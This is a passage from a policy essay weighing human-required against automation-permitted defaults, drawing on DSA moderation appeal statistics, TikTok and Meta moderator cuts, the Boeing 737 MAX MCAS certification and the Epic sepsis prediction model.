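Platforms fully or partly reversed 39.1 percent of those 45.3 million decisions. Maynard reports that the rates ranged from 9.6 percent at YouTube to 93.5 percent at the online marketplace SHEIN, with TikTok at 46.2 percent. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints and did not disclose the outcomes. According to the European Commission, users have contested 165 million decisions since the DSA took effect, and platforms have reversed 30 percent of them.

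Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing to "a self-graded error rate". But people choose whether to complain, and the choice affects the result. Let e be the share of removals that are wrong, a the share of wrongly removed posts whose authors complain, and b the share of rightly removed posts whose authors complain. If reviewers decide every complaint correctly, the reversal rate is

ea / (ea + (1 − e)b).

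The table gives an invented example of two platforms that each remove a million posts.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of those authors who complain | 9 percent | 49 percent |
| Successful complaints | 9,000 | 9,800 |
| Right removals | 900,000 | 980,000 |
| Share of those authors who complain | 2 percent | 2 percent |
| Unsuccessful complaints | 18,000 | 19,600 |
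| Reversal rate | 33 percent | 33 percent |

Platform A makes five times as many mistakes as Platform B but has the same reversal rate. Its users may not know how to complain, or may think complaining is pointless.

The range of possible error rates is even wider for Facebook's removals for what it calls cybersecurity violations. In the first half of 2025 it removed about 1.58 million such items, received 41,000 complaints and restored 39,000 items, or 94 percent of those contested. Assuming all the complaints concerned removals from that period, 2.5 percent of the removals were wrong if every uncontested one was right, and 94 percent were wrong if the uncontested removals were wrong as often as the contested ones.

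Reviewers also make mistakes when they decide complaints, and some reversals are second opinions on borderline posts. The complaint procedure may make mistakes more likely. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the European Commission's preliminary view that Meta made it difficult for users to explain why they disagreed with a decision or to supply evidence. Meta denies breaching the DSA.

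To estimate its error rate, a platform has to check removals whether or not anyone complained. Meta published such an estimate for the third quarter of 2025, judging that about one in ten of its removals worldwide was wrong. In the first half of that year, Facebook reversed 35 percent of contested removals in the EU. The one-in-ten figure is more informative because it isn't limited to contested removals, although Meta was judging its own work.

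### Losing by default outside the platform

A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body. By Maynard's count, platforms lost 85.5 percent of the 7,770 disputes that these bodies decided in the second half of 2025. Many of the losses were probably procedural, so the figure is weaker evidence of poor moderation than it appears.

Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body, asks the platform for the contested content and may decide for the user by default if nothing arrives within 30 days. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) records 7,378 default decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, 72 percent of all its decisions. In the nearly 3,000 cases where the centre could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59 percent of the time. It received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but got the content it needed in fewer than 150.

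The default decisions put the burden of production on the platform, which holds the evidence. A party that fails to produce evidence in an ordinary lawsuit can lose money, but here the platform loses very little because the decisions are not binding. Meta reports that it implemented 32 percent of the decisions on Facebook disputes in the first half of 2025. Few users get this far. In *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute* (Jahangir, 2025), Thomas Hughes, the head of the centre, said that platforms do too little to inform users of their right to bring a dispute.

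### When YouTube sent its moderators home

A sudden change in how a platform moderates can reveal more than a single reversal rate can. In March 2020, COVID-19 kept many moderators out of the office, and YouTube let its software remove more videos without human review. The table shows YouTube's own enforcement figures for the quarters before and after the change, with percentages calculated from them.

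| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 160,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7 percent | 2.9 percent |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25 percent | 49 percent |

Uploaders appealed almost the same share of removals in both quarters but won twice as often in the second. If 166,000 of the second quarter's appeals succeeded at the first quarter's rate, about 75 percent of the other 159,000 must have succeeded. The additional removals therefore seem to have been much less accurate than the usual ones. Even so, YouTube reinstated only 1.4 percent of the videos it removed in the second quarter, and the figures don't show how many of the rest were mistakes.

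The comparison between software and people is imperfect because YouTube, by its own account, chose to remove too much rather than too little, and because the pandemic also changed what people uploaded. In sensitive areas such as violent extremism and child safety, YouTube accepted lower accuracy, and removals more than tripled. With a different setting, the same software might have removed fewer legitimate videos and missed more harmful ones. YouTube limited the damage by putting more resources into appeals and by generally not penalising channels for videos that no person had reviewed. By September it was bringing moderators back.

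Facebook also lost reviewers in 2020, with a different result. It acted on less material about suicide and self-injury and couldn't always offer appeals. When a platform suspends appeals, fewer of its mistakes appear in its statistics, regardless of how many it makes.

### Replacing moderators at TikTok and Meta

Moderation software has improved greatly since 2020, and platforms are now replacing moderators by choice. TikTok reported 3,738 moderators covering the EU for the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024 (Social Media Today, 2026). In that half-year it removed about 104 million uploads, 94.1 percent of them without human review.

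In 2025 TikTok also put more than 400 trust and safety jobs in London at risk. Union leaders and online safety campaigners wrote an open letter asking MPs to investigate, according to the TUC's *Unions and online safety campaigners call on MPs to stop TikTok*. Unions also accused the company of trying to stop staff from unionising, because it had announced the cuts eight days before a vote on union recognition. According to The Independent, TikTok said the decision was global and unrelated to the vote.

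The House of Commons science committee asked TikTok whether it had assessed the risk to users. TikTok replied that "the evidence suggests" the changes would make moderation faster and more effective, but it did not share its data or risk assessment, according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs' concerns over AI moderation* (2025). The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, said TikTok had "come up empty" and urged the government and Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, to do more. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risks of a significant change before making it. If the changes were significant, TikTok should have had an assessment to share, but the committee could not make the job cuts conditional on it.

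TikTok responded that it removes over 99 percent of violating content before anyone reports it, and more than 90 percent before anyone views it. Both figures leave out the content that TikTok never removes. If users upload 1,000 harmful videos and TikTok removes 500 of them, including 495 before anyone reports them, it can claim 99 percent even though the other 500 stay up.

TikTok's accuracy figures are more relevant but hard to interpret. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives an accuracy rate of 99.2 percent for the first half of 2025. Social Media Today reports that TikTok told regulators 97.6 percent of automated decisions in the second half had proved correct. If the two figures measure the same thing, the error rate tripled from 0.8 to 2.4 percent, but TikTok describes them differently, so they may not be comparable.

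Neither figure is easy to reconcile with TikTok's complaints data. In the second half of 2025, TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2 percent of 15.4 million complaints, or about 7.1 million cases. That would be 2.4 percent of almost 300 million decisions. Either the accuracy figure covers far more than removed videos, or TikTok doesn't count every reversal as an error.

Meta has publicly set itself a stricter test. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), it promises to compare new systems with its most experienced reviewers and to switch only when the AI has consistently outperformed existing methods in every test. This is close to a human-required default, except that Meta sets the test, judges the results and decides what to publish.

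Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely less on the outside firms that supply moderators, and gave some early results. One system found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as review teams did, with a mistake rate more than 60 percent lower. Another stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. The first result compares software with people doing the same job, which is the right kind of evidence, although Meta gave no sample sizes or absolute error rates. The second shows that the software catches scams the existing teams miss, but not that Meta can do without those teams, because they may catch scams that the software misses.

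People will still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts and on reports to the police. For other decisions, relying more on software increases the risk of correlated errors. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug more than doubled wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025.

### Stricter rules for terrorist content and copyright

EU law requires more human involvement for two kinds of content. Under the terrorist content regulation, which has applied since June 2022, a platform has one hour to remove material after a national authority orders it to. The authority has already judged the content, so the platform only has to carry out the order. An authority can also require a platform exposed to terrorist content to take its own measures. If these involve automated tools, Article 5(3) requires safeguards, in particular human oversight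 and verification, to avoid removing legitimate material.

Enarsson contrasts this emphasis on human oversight with the DSA, which seldom explicitly states the need for human judgement. The difference makes sense because identifying terrorist content depends so much on context. The same clip can be recruitment propaganda on one account and part of a news report on another.

Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive makes large sharing platforms liable for unlicensed uploads unless they have made their best efforts to get a licence and to block works that rightsholders identify. Large platforms do this with matching software, such as YouTube's Content ID, which compares uploads with reference files. The software can detect ten seconds of a song but can't reliably identify parody, which the directive protects. If a user complains, the directive requires decisions to remove or block the upload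 to be "subject to human review". The same phrase in the DSA's preamble arguably refers to systems rather than decisions, so a platform would find it harder to argue under the directive that supervising the software is enough.

Poland challenged Article 17 in the EU's Court of Justice, which upheld it in 2022. The Court added that a filter would be incompatible with freedom of expression if it could not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content. This comes close to requiring moderation software to perform well before a platform uses it, but the Court set no maximum error rate.

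### Who can complain about a harmful post

When a platform removes a post, the person who posted it should get a notice and can then complain, but nobody gets a notice when software overlooks a threat. The DSA does let people who report a post complain if the platform leaves it up. In the first half of 2025, Facebook received 1.94 million such complaints about posts and similar content, and it removed the content in 10 percent of cases. By comparison, 35 percent of complaints against removals succeeded.

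Appeals Centre Europe found the opposite pattern. Where it could review the content, it disagreed with platforms in 63 percent of cases about content they had left up and in 52 percent of cases about content they had removed. It disagreed in 70 percent of cases about reported hate speech that stayed up. Facebook may be too quick to dismiss people who report posts, or the few who take their reports to a dispute body may have unusually strong cases.

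Both procedures depend on someone seeing the post and reporting it. A person threatened in a closed group may not know about the threat, and the victim of a fraudulent advertisement may recognise the fraud only after losing money. Neither procedure catches harmful posts that the software misses and nobody reports, and platforms can estimate how common such posts are only by checking random samples of what users see.

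Meta estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content. The estimate depends on who labels the sample. In late 2025 the figure for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. It has since begun using AI to help measure prevalence. If similar models remove posts and estimate how many harmful ones remain, both can miss the same posts. Meta could test for this by having people label part of each sample without seeing the model's answers.

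## The case for requiring a human, and the gaps it leaves

Where mistakes are harder to undo than a wrongly removed post, lawmakers often insist on keeping a person in the decision. In US government, a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI, according to Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. The argument for a human-required default has four premises:

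1. Removing a human wrongly costs more than keeping one needlessly.
2. Whoever proposes the automation holds the data about it and gains from it.
3. A person catches errors that the machine makes.
4. A person can answer for a decision, and a machine can't.

The premise about costs supports a high standard of proof, and the premise about data supports placing the burden of proof on the maker. But neither justifies keeping a person who catches no errors and can't fairly be held responsible for the result.

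### Keeping a human has victims too

If a tired radiologist misses a cancer that available software would have found, the decision to keep the radiologist has harmed the patient. Lobel argues that lawmakers neglect such harms. They have proposed many bans and limits on AI, but virtually no laws requiring automation where it has proved safer. Lobel wants people to have a right to demand AI that outperforms humans, and institutions to have a duty to use it. In some circumstances, Lobel's proposal would forbid human intervention.

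One of Lobel's examples is a California bill to require a human safety operator in every self-driving truck. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2023 and a nearly identical one in 2024. Lobel agrees with the veto because an operator who overrides the software could make the truck less safe. Supporters also wanted to protect truckers' jobs, which Lobel considers a serious but separate problem. The distinction is useful because a job guarantee presented as a safety rule avoids scrutiny both as a safety measure and as a way to protect jobs.

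Some of Lobel's evidence is weaker. Lobel cites a US government figure that human error accounts for 94 percent of serious road crashes. This doesn't show how many crashes a machine would prevent, because it leaves out the crashes human drivers avoid and the new ones machines would cause. Lobel also points out that airliners may fly only 1,000 feet above one another if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. But this is close to what a human-required default demands, since the pilots are still in their seats and can disconnect the autopilot, and the airline has to meet the accuracy requirement first.

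Lobel's duty to automate and a default that requires a human also differ less than they seem to. The duty begins once someone has shown that the machine outperforms people, and at that point the default would allow automation too. The two approaches conflict while the evidence is incomplete, when the consequences of waiting for more evidence matter.

Suppose a regulator could approve a machine now or wait two years for a trial. If the machine works, it will save 100 lives a year, so waiting would lead to 200 avoidable deaths. If it doesn't, it will cause 300 deaths a year, or 600 over the two years. By the earlier formula for the standard of proof, the regulator should approve the machine now only if it is more than 75 percent likely to work (600 / 800). But if the regulator could detect the harm and withdraw the machine after six months, a wrong approval would cause 150 deaths, and the threshold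 would fall to 43 percent (150 / 350).

The premise about costs is therefore strongest where harm is sudden or hard to detect, as in aviation. It is weaker where regulators can stop a failing machine quickly and people suffer while they wait.

Neither requiring nor banning a human guarantees a better result. In *The Ironies of Automation Law*, Jones (2015) examined five legal responses to automation, including rules on railway safety, automated phone calls and automated decisions about Europeans. Jones concluded that lawmakers who simply insert or remove a human often leave the value they wanted to protect less secure, because they ignore how much the person and the machine depend on each other. This counts against both Lobel's proposed bans on human intervention and blanket requirements for a human.

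### Who holds the data

The premise about data is well supported. Aircraft manufacturers didn't tell EASA's researchers how their equipment would make up for a sleeping pilot, and TikTok told MPs that its evidence was favourable but didn't share it. A party that gains from a change and controls the evidence has reason to publish only the favourable part.

However, this argument justifies making the proposer produce the evidence, but doesn't show how strong it has to be. The proposer may also lack some of the evidence. To show that its software matches a hospital's radiologists, a maker needs to know how often they miss tumours. The hospital can find out, but it may not want to, and its radiologists may have jobs and reputations at stake. If the maker bears the whole burden of proof, a hospital can block the change by never measuring its errors. A fairer rule would have each side produce the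 evidence it controls.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and the supplier of a system must enable the people overseeing it "to remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the bias arises in the organisation using the system, where the supplier doesn't set the workload or the targets. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. Proving that automation bias distorted a decision requires knowing what an unbiased person would have decided, and for many decisions nobody knows this.

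### Whether people catch the machine's errors

Human review can't prevent many errors if reviewers mostly accept what the machine proposes. The largest body of evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together.

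To compare different tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each difference in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the human or the AI, by 0.23. An organisation that cared only about the performance measured would therefore have done better, on average, to use the stronger of the two alone.

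The average combines two opposite results. In experiments where people outperformed the AI, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone. In experiments where the AI outperformed people, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Two tasks from one of the studies illustrate the difference, with the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy in both.

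| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 percent correct | 73 percent | 69 percent |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81 percent correct | 73 percent | 90 percent |

Removing the person would have raised accuracy by 4 percentage points for hotel reviews and lowered it by 17 for birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. If so, people are least able to check a machine that is better than they are, which is the kind someone would propose to run without a human.

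On average, people did not do significantly better when the AI explained its answer or showed how confident it was, two popular remedies. Explanations may still help in particular settings, but a regulator shouldn't assume that they make a nominal human check effective.

These results don't settle whether to remove a person from an aircraft or a hospital. Many of the participants were students or people recruited online, and the experiments mostly measured ordinary performance. As the earlier example of weighted errors showed, a person who slightly lowers average accuracy can still be worth keeping if they catch the few fatal errors. AI has also improved greatly since 2023, so if the pattern still holds, more tasks are now like the hotel reviews and fewer are like the birds.

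Studies of doctors have had similarly mixed results. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers. A randomly chosen half received advice that contained deliberate errors on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73 percent on average, compared with about 85 percent for the rest.

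The trial was small. It also had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. But these doctors had more preparation than most clinicians get, and they still missed many errors. Making people aware of automation bias, as the AI Act requires, is probably not enough to prevent it.

Using AI may also erode the skill that a checker needs. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find polyps. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4 percent of the time before it was introduced and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, a hospital that measures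 its doctors' skill before installing the software will overestimate how well they can check it a year later.

The Swedish breast-screening trial was more encouraging, but it didn't test software alone, so it can't show how much the remaining radiologist added. Better evidence for keeping both comes from a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases, described in the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. Groups that mixed humans and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only humans or only AI systems, because the two made different errors that tended to cancel out. People and machines may therefore fail together on some hard cases, as described earlier, but not on others.

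The study combined diagnoses that doctors and AI systems had made separately, but a typical reviewer sees the machine's answer first and may repeat its errors. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore have the doctor record a diagnosis before seeing the software's. This takes longer than approving a suggestion, so it gives up some of the savings that make the software attractive.

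### Who takes the blame

Even a person who catches few errors might be worth keeping if it means someone answers for the decision. A patient can ask a doctor for their reasons, complain about them or sue them. But the person who answers may not be the one who could have prevented the harm.

Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the company that built it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside.

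One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed sensors became blocked and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots made serious mistakes. But *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), notes that French investigators also found that the stream of failure messages had not helped the pilots diagnose the problem quickly. Explaining the crash only by the pilots' mistakes would leave those messages unchanged for the next crew.

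Blame can improve safety only if it falls on someone who could have acted differently. The premise about responsibility therefore depends on the four conditions for a real check. A reviewer with ten seconds per file can lose their job over a bad decision, but that threat doesn't give them more time to read. Following the machine may be the easiest way for them to protect themselves, because a bad decision is simpler to defend if the system recommended it than if they overrode the system.

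Responsibility also doesn't require a person to make each decision. The maker of the eye-screening system IDx-DR accepts liability for its software by contract, so patients have a company to pursue even though no clinician interprets their photographs. By contrast, Utah's agreement with Doctronic lets a clinician's name appear on prescriptions that the AI renewed and protects that clinician from professional discipline. Patients may see the name and wrongly assume that the clinician made the decision.

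A person can still offer things that a company's liability does not, such as listening to an unusual explanation and making an exception. These are good reasons to give people access to a human with the power to change the outcome, but weaker reasons to have someone sign every decision.

### Making institutions prove that oversight works

The doubts about error-catching and blame suggest that requiring a human by default can provide false comfort. Ben Green develops this criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which reviews 41 policies and finds that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them. As a result, the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable without fixing them, and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause.

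The harm comes from how the safeguard affects the decision to adopt a system. A city council might reject software that wrongly flags many families for investigation, but accept it if a social worker has the final say. If the social worker nearly always agrees with the software, the council has approved software with little more protection than the version it would have rejected.

Green proposes replacing the assumption of human oversight with a burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. For the social workers, suitable evidence might be the share of planted errors they catch.

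The proposal corrects an imbalance in the human-required default, under which a maker must prove that the machine is good enough to work alone, but nobody has to prove that the person is good enough to supervise it. Testing the person and machine together takes time, and an agency may have to repeat the tests when either changes. The proposal also still needs a default. If an agency can't show that its oversight works, it can't use the algorithm, and social workers decide unaided, though nobody has tested how accurate they are either.

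### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator accepts a human safeguard without testing it properly. Every flight had two trained pilots who could overrule the software, so the aircraft met any ordinary requirement to have a human in the decision. Two of these aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counteract this. MCAS operated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. If a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer, the horizontal surface on the tail, to push the nose down. A false reading from one sensor was enough to trigger this. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with switches on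 the control wheel, but if the sensor still indicated a steep angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Boeing classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" instead of "catastrophic". That raised the permitted rate from one in a billion flying hours to one in 100,000, and meant that a single failure could be allowed to cause it. The NTSB found that the milder rating depended on Boeing's assumption, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would readily recognise the problem, correct it without exceptional skill or strength, act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and follow a memorised procedure if the movements continued.

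Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but it didn't simulate the faulty sensor that would trigger MCAS in practice. The pilots in those tests therefore never faced the fault's other effects, including airspeed and altitude readings that differed between the two sides of the cockpit and a violently shaking control column that warned of a stall.

Boeing also had evidence that it was wrong about how quickly pilots would respond. It had assumed that they could respond in about four seconds, according to CBS News, but in a 2012 simulator session one of its test pilots took more than ten. The pilot considered the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded it in six internal reports over several years but never told the FAA or its customers. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, the four-second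 estimate helped to put the failure in the "major" class. This strongly supports the premise about data, because the regulator could not consider a result that Boeing had not disclosed.

The sources disagree about whether Boeing reassessed the safety of MCAS after expanding it to work at lower speeds. Aviation Week reports that the company failed to rerun its safety assessments. The NTSB records that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after a change in March 2016 and did not change its rating. Even if that re-evaluation took place, the tests the NTSB reviewed left out the additional alarms.

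### Three flights with the same fault

The fault first appeared on a Lion Air flight in October 2018. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the motor that moved the stabilizer. He switched it back on, saw the problem return almost immediately, and disconnected it again. The crew adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight.

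On 29 October, a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta with the same fault. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered the pushes with the switches on the control wheel but didn't fully correct the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

Nine days later, the FAA responded to the failure of the human safeguard by giving crews better instructions. In an emergency directive, it described the effects of a false sensor reading and told crews to use the existing procedure, including the cutout switches.

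On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 gave a false reading shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. The pilots discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. But the nose was already trimmed downward, so the pilots had to keep pulling hard to hold the aircraft level. About half a minute before the crash, the switches seem to have been back in their normal position. The pilots briefly trimmed the nose up, and five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. All 157 people aboard died.

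One of the three crews had saved the aircraft. Three cases are far too few to estimate how often pilots in general would succeed, but Boeing's rating was justified only if they succeeded almost every time. If MCAS could misfire once in 100,000 hours, and crashes from this cause had to occur no more than once in a billion hours, pilots could fail in at most one misfire out of 10,000. By the rule of three, supporting that figure would take 30,000 realistic trials without a failure. The safety assessment included no estimate of how often pilots would fail.

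A congressional investigation led by Democrats also blamed Boeing's lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). Those failures made the crashes more likely, but better disclosure alone would not have fixed the certification method. Certification required Boeing to prove that the machine was safe, but let it assume that pilots would handle failures. This assumption reduced how much Boeing had to prove, because a failure that pilots could supposedly handle counted as less severe.

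### What changed in US law and certification

Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, pointed to a gap between how Boeing and the FAA had expected pilots to respond and how these crews did. The board did not use its report to judge the pilots. Its seven recommendations to the FAA included requiring manufacturers to consider every alarm that might accompany a failure and developing reliable ways to test assumptions about pilots. In 2002, the FAA and industry had already warned in a joint study that no method existed for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design.

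Congress changed the law in December 2020. Under the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements*, a manufacturer seeking certification for a large new or modified airliner must show that it has made realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond to abnormal conditions. The assumptions must be based on test data, analysis or another form of technical validation, and take account of what human-factors experts generally accept. This puts the burden of proof on the party that relies on the human safeguard, as Green would. But the duty begins only after the FAA has issued a particular set of regulations.

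The law also requires the FAA to independently review a manufacturer's proposals for pilot training. Until the FAA has set the training requirements, the manufacturer can't offer buyers a discount tied to how little training their pilots will need. New airliner designs must have an alerting system that separates urgent warnings from lesser ones and helps the crew decide what to do first. Congress exempted designs whose makers had applied for certification before the law passed. For the MAX, it instead required safety improvements on a timetable that starts when the FAA certifies the 737-10, the largest version.

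The FAA now asks manufacturers for more evidence about pilots, too. Its *AC 25.1309-1B* (2024) says a manufacturer that relies on the crew to handle a failure should verify that the crew will recognise the warning and can reasonably be expected to act in time, and should consider what happens if they don't. In complex situations, the manufacturer may need to confirm expert judgement in a simulator or in flight. In Europe, FlightGlobal reports, EASA has proposed making manufacturers justify their assumptions about crews more rigorously, because a "disparity may exist" between those assumptions and what crews actually do.

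The guidance requires engineers to estimate how often a sensor will fail, but not how often a pilot will, because the FAA considers it infeasible at present to calculate the probability of a crew error. If the warning seems recognisable and the workload isn't excessive, the manufacturer may assume that the pilots will respond successfully, which in effect sets their probability of error to zero.

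A manufacturer could establish an upper limit on the probability that a crew fails to recover, though the exact probability may be impossible to determine. Suppose it put 300 ordinary airline crews in a simulator and, without warning, exposed them to the false sensor reading and every alarm that comes with it. If all 300 recovered, the rule of three would support a failure rate of no more than 1 percent. To keep crashes below one in a billion hours, the software could then misfire no more than once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times stricter than the limit for a "major" failure. If even a few crews crashed, the manufacturer would have to make the software safer still or stop relying on pilots to recover when it misfires.

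## The case for permitting automation, and the gaps it leaves

Putting 300 airline crews through a simulator takes time and money, and people meanwhile go without a machine that may be better than what they have. An automation-permitted default avoids the wait by letting the machine start work and relying on its record in use for evidence. US lenders and online platforms already operate largely on this basis. It is a reasonable approach if four things are true:

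1. People will notice if the machine does harm.
2. Those it harms can complain and prove their case.
3. Someone can undo its errors.
4. The human can come back if the machine disappoints.

When all four conditions hold, wrongly removing the human does limited damage, which lowers C1 in the earlier formula and therefore the standard of proof.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. One in three patients who die in hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't tell at first whether a patient has sepsis. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds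 of hospitals adopted it. When the FDA first authorised an AI sepsis tool, from a different company, MedTech Dive noted that hospitals had already been using such tools without the agency's review.

The model advised clinicians rather than replacing them, so doctors and nurses were there to notice if it performed badly. This should have been an easy test of the first premise.

The best-known check came in 2021, when University of Michigan researchers tested the model on their own hospital's patients. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67 percent, even though it raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays. Only 183 of the 843 cases it identified involved patients who had not received antibiotics promptly.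 Staff would have had to respond to alerts for 38 patients for each one the model might have helped.

Epic had reported that, given one patient who develops sepsis and one who doesn't, its model would give the first a higher score 76 to 83 percent of the time. The Michigan researchers found that it did so 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. One of them, Karandeep Singh, explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The model had therefore partly learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis.

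*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the model's accuracy depended on clinicians having already acted. In 77,582 stays at the same hospital, the model ranked patients correctly 62 percent of the time when the study counted every score from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The figure fell to 47 percent, slightly worse than guessing, when it counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered tests or treatment for sepsis. A hospital that relied less on its clinicians because of the higher figure would have lost some of the work that made the model look accurate.

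Epic disputed the 2021 study. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic argued that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag many possible cases, and had skipped the tuning each hospital needs to do. Epic also said that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might have missed. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that Epic also complained that the researchers had defined sepsis differently and ignored two published evaluations.

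Some of this is fair. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition, and 183 patients are worth finding if staff can cope with the alerts. But a higher threshold would have missed even more cases. As Kamran and colleagues explain, the threshold was also the one Michigan's hospital used, and it was within the range Epic recommended.

The study did not examine whether the model had killed anyone, and nobody showed that it had. If the model harmed patients, it was probably because staff stopped paying attention to alerts or took the absence of an alert as reassurance. In the records, a patient harmed this way looks like any other patient with sepsis. Doctors and nurses at hundreds of hospitals each saw only a few cases, and the pattern was found only when researchers analyzed tens of thousands of records using their own definition of sepsis. People are much less likely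 to notice harm when a machine fails to prevent a common event than when it causes an unusual one.

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, a few months before the study appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). Hospitals can adjust this version using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It ranked patients correctly 82 to 92 percent of the time, depending on the system, compared with 65 to 84 percent for the original. When it was set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, about 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

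The new study counted only patients for whom clinicians eventually ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a case that both the model and the clinicians missed would not be counted as a miss. It also did not measure whether the model saved lives.

Noticing a problem doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the original.

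### Proving a claim without the evidence

If a patient dies of sepsis in a hospital where such a model gave no alert, a family that wants to sue needs the patient's scores, the alert threshold and the hospital's reasons for choosing it. The hospital and the software company hold all of these, and the family may not know that a model was running. They may also struggle to decide whom to sue. Fernández Llorca and colleagues list developers, data collectors, annotators, component suppliers and users among the parties who may share responsibility for an AI system.

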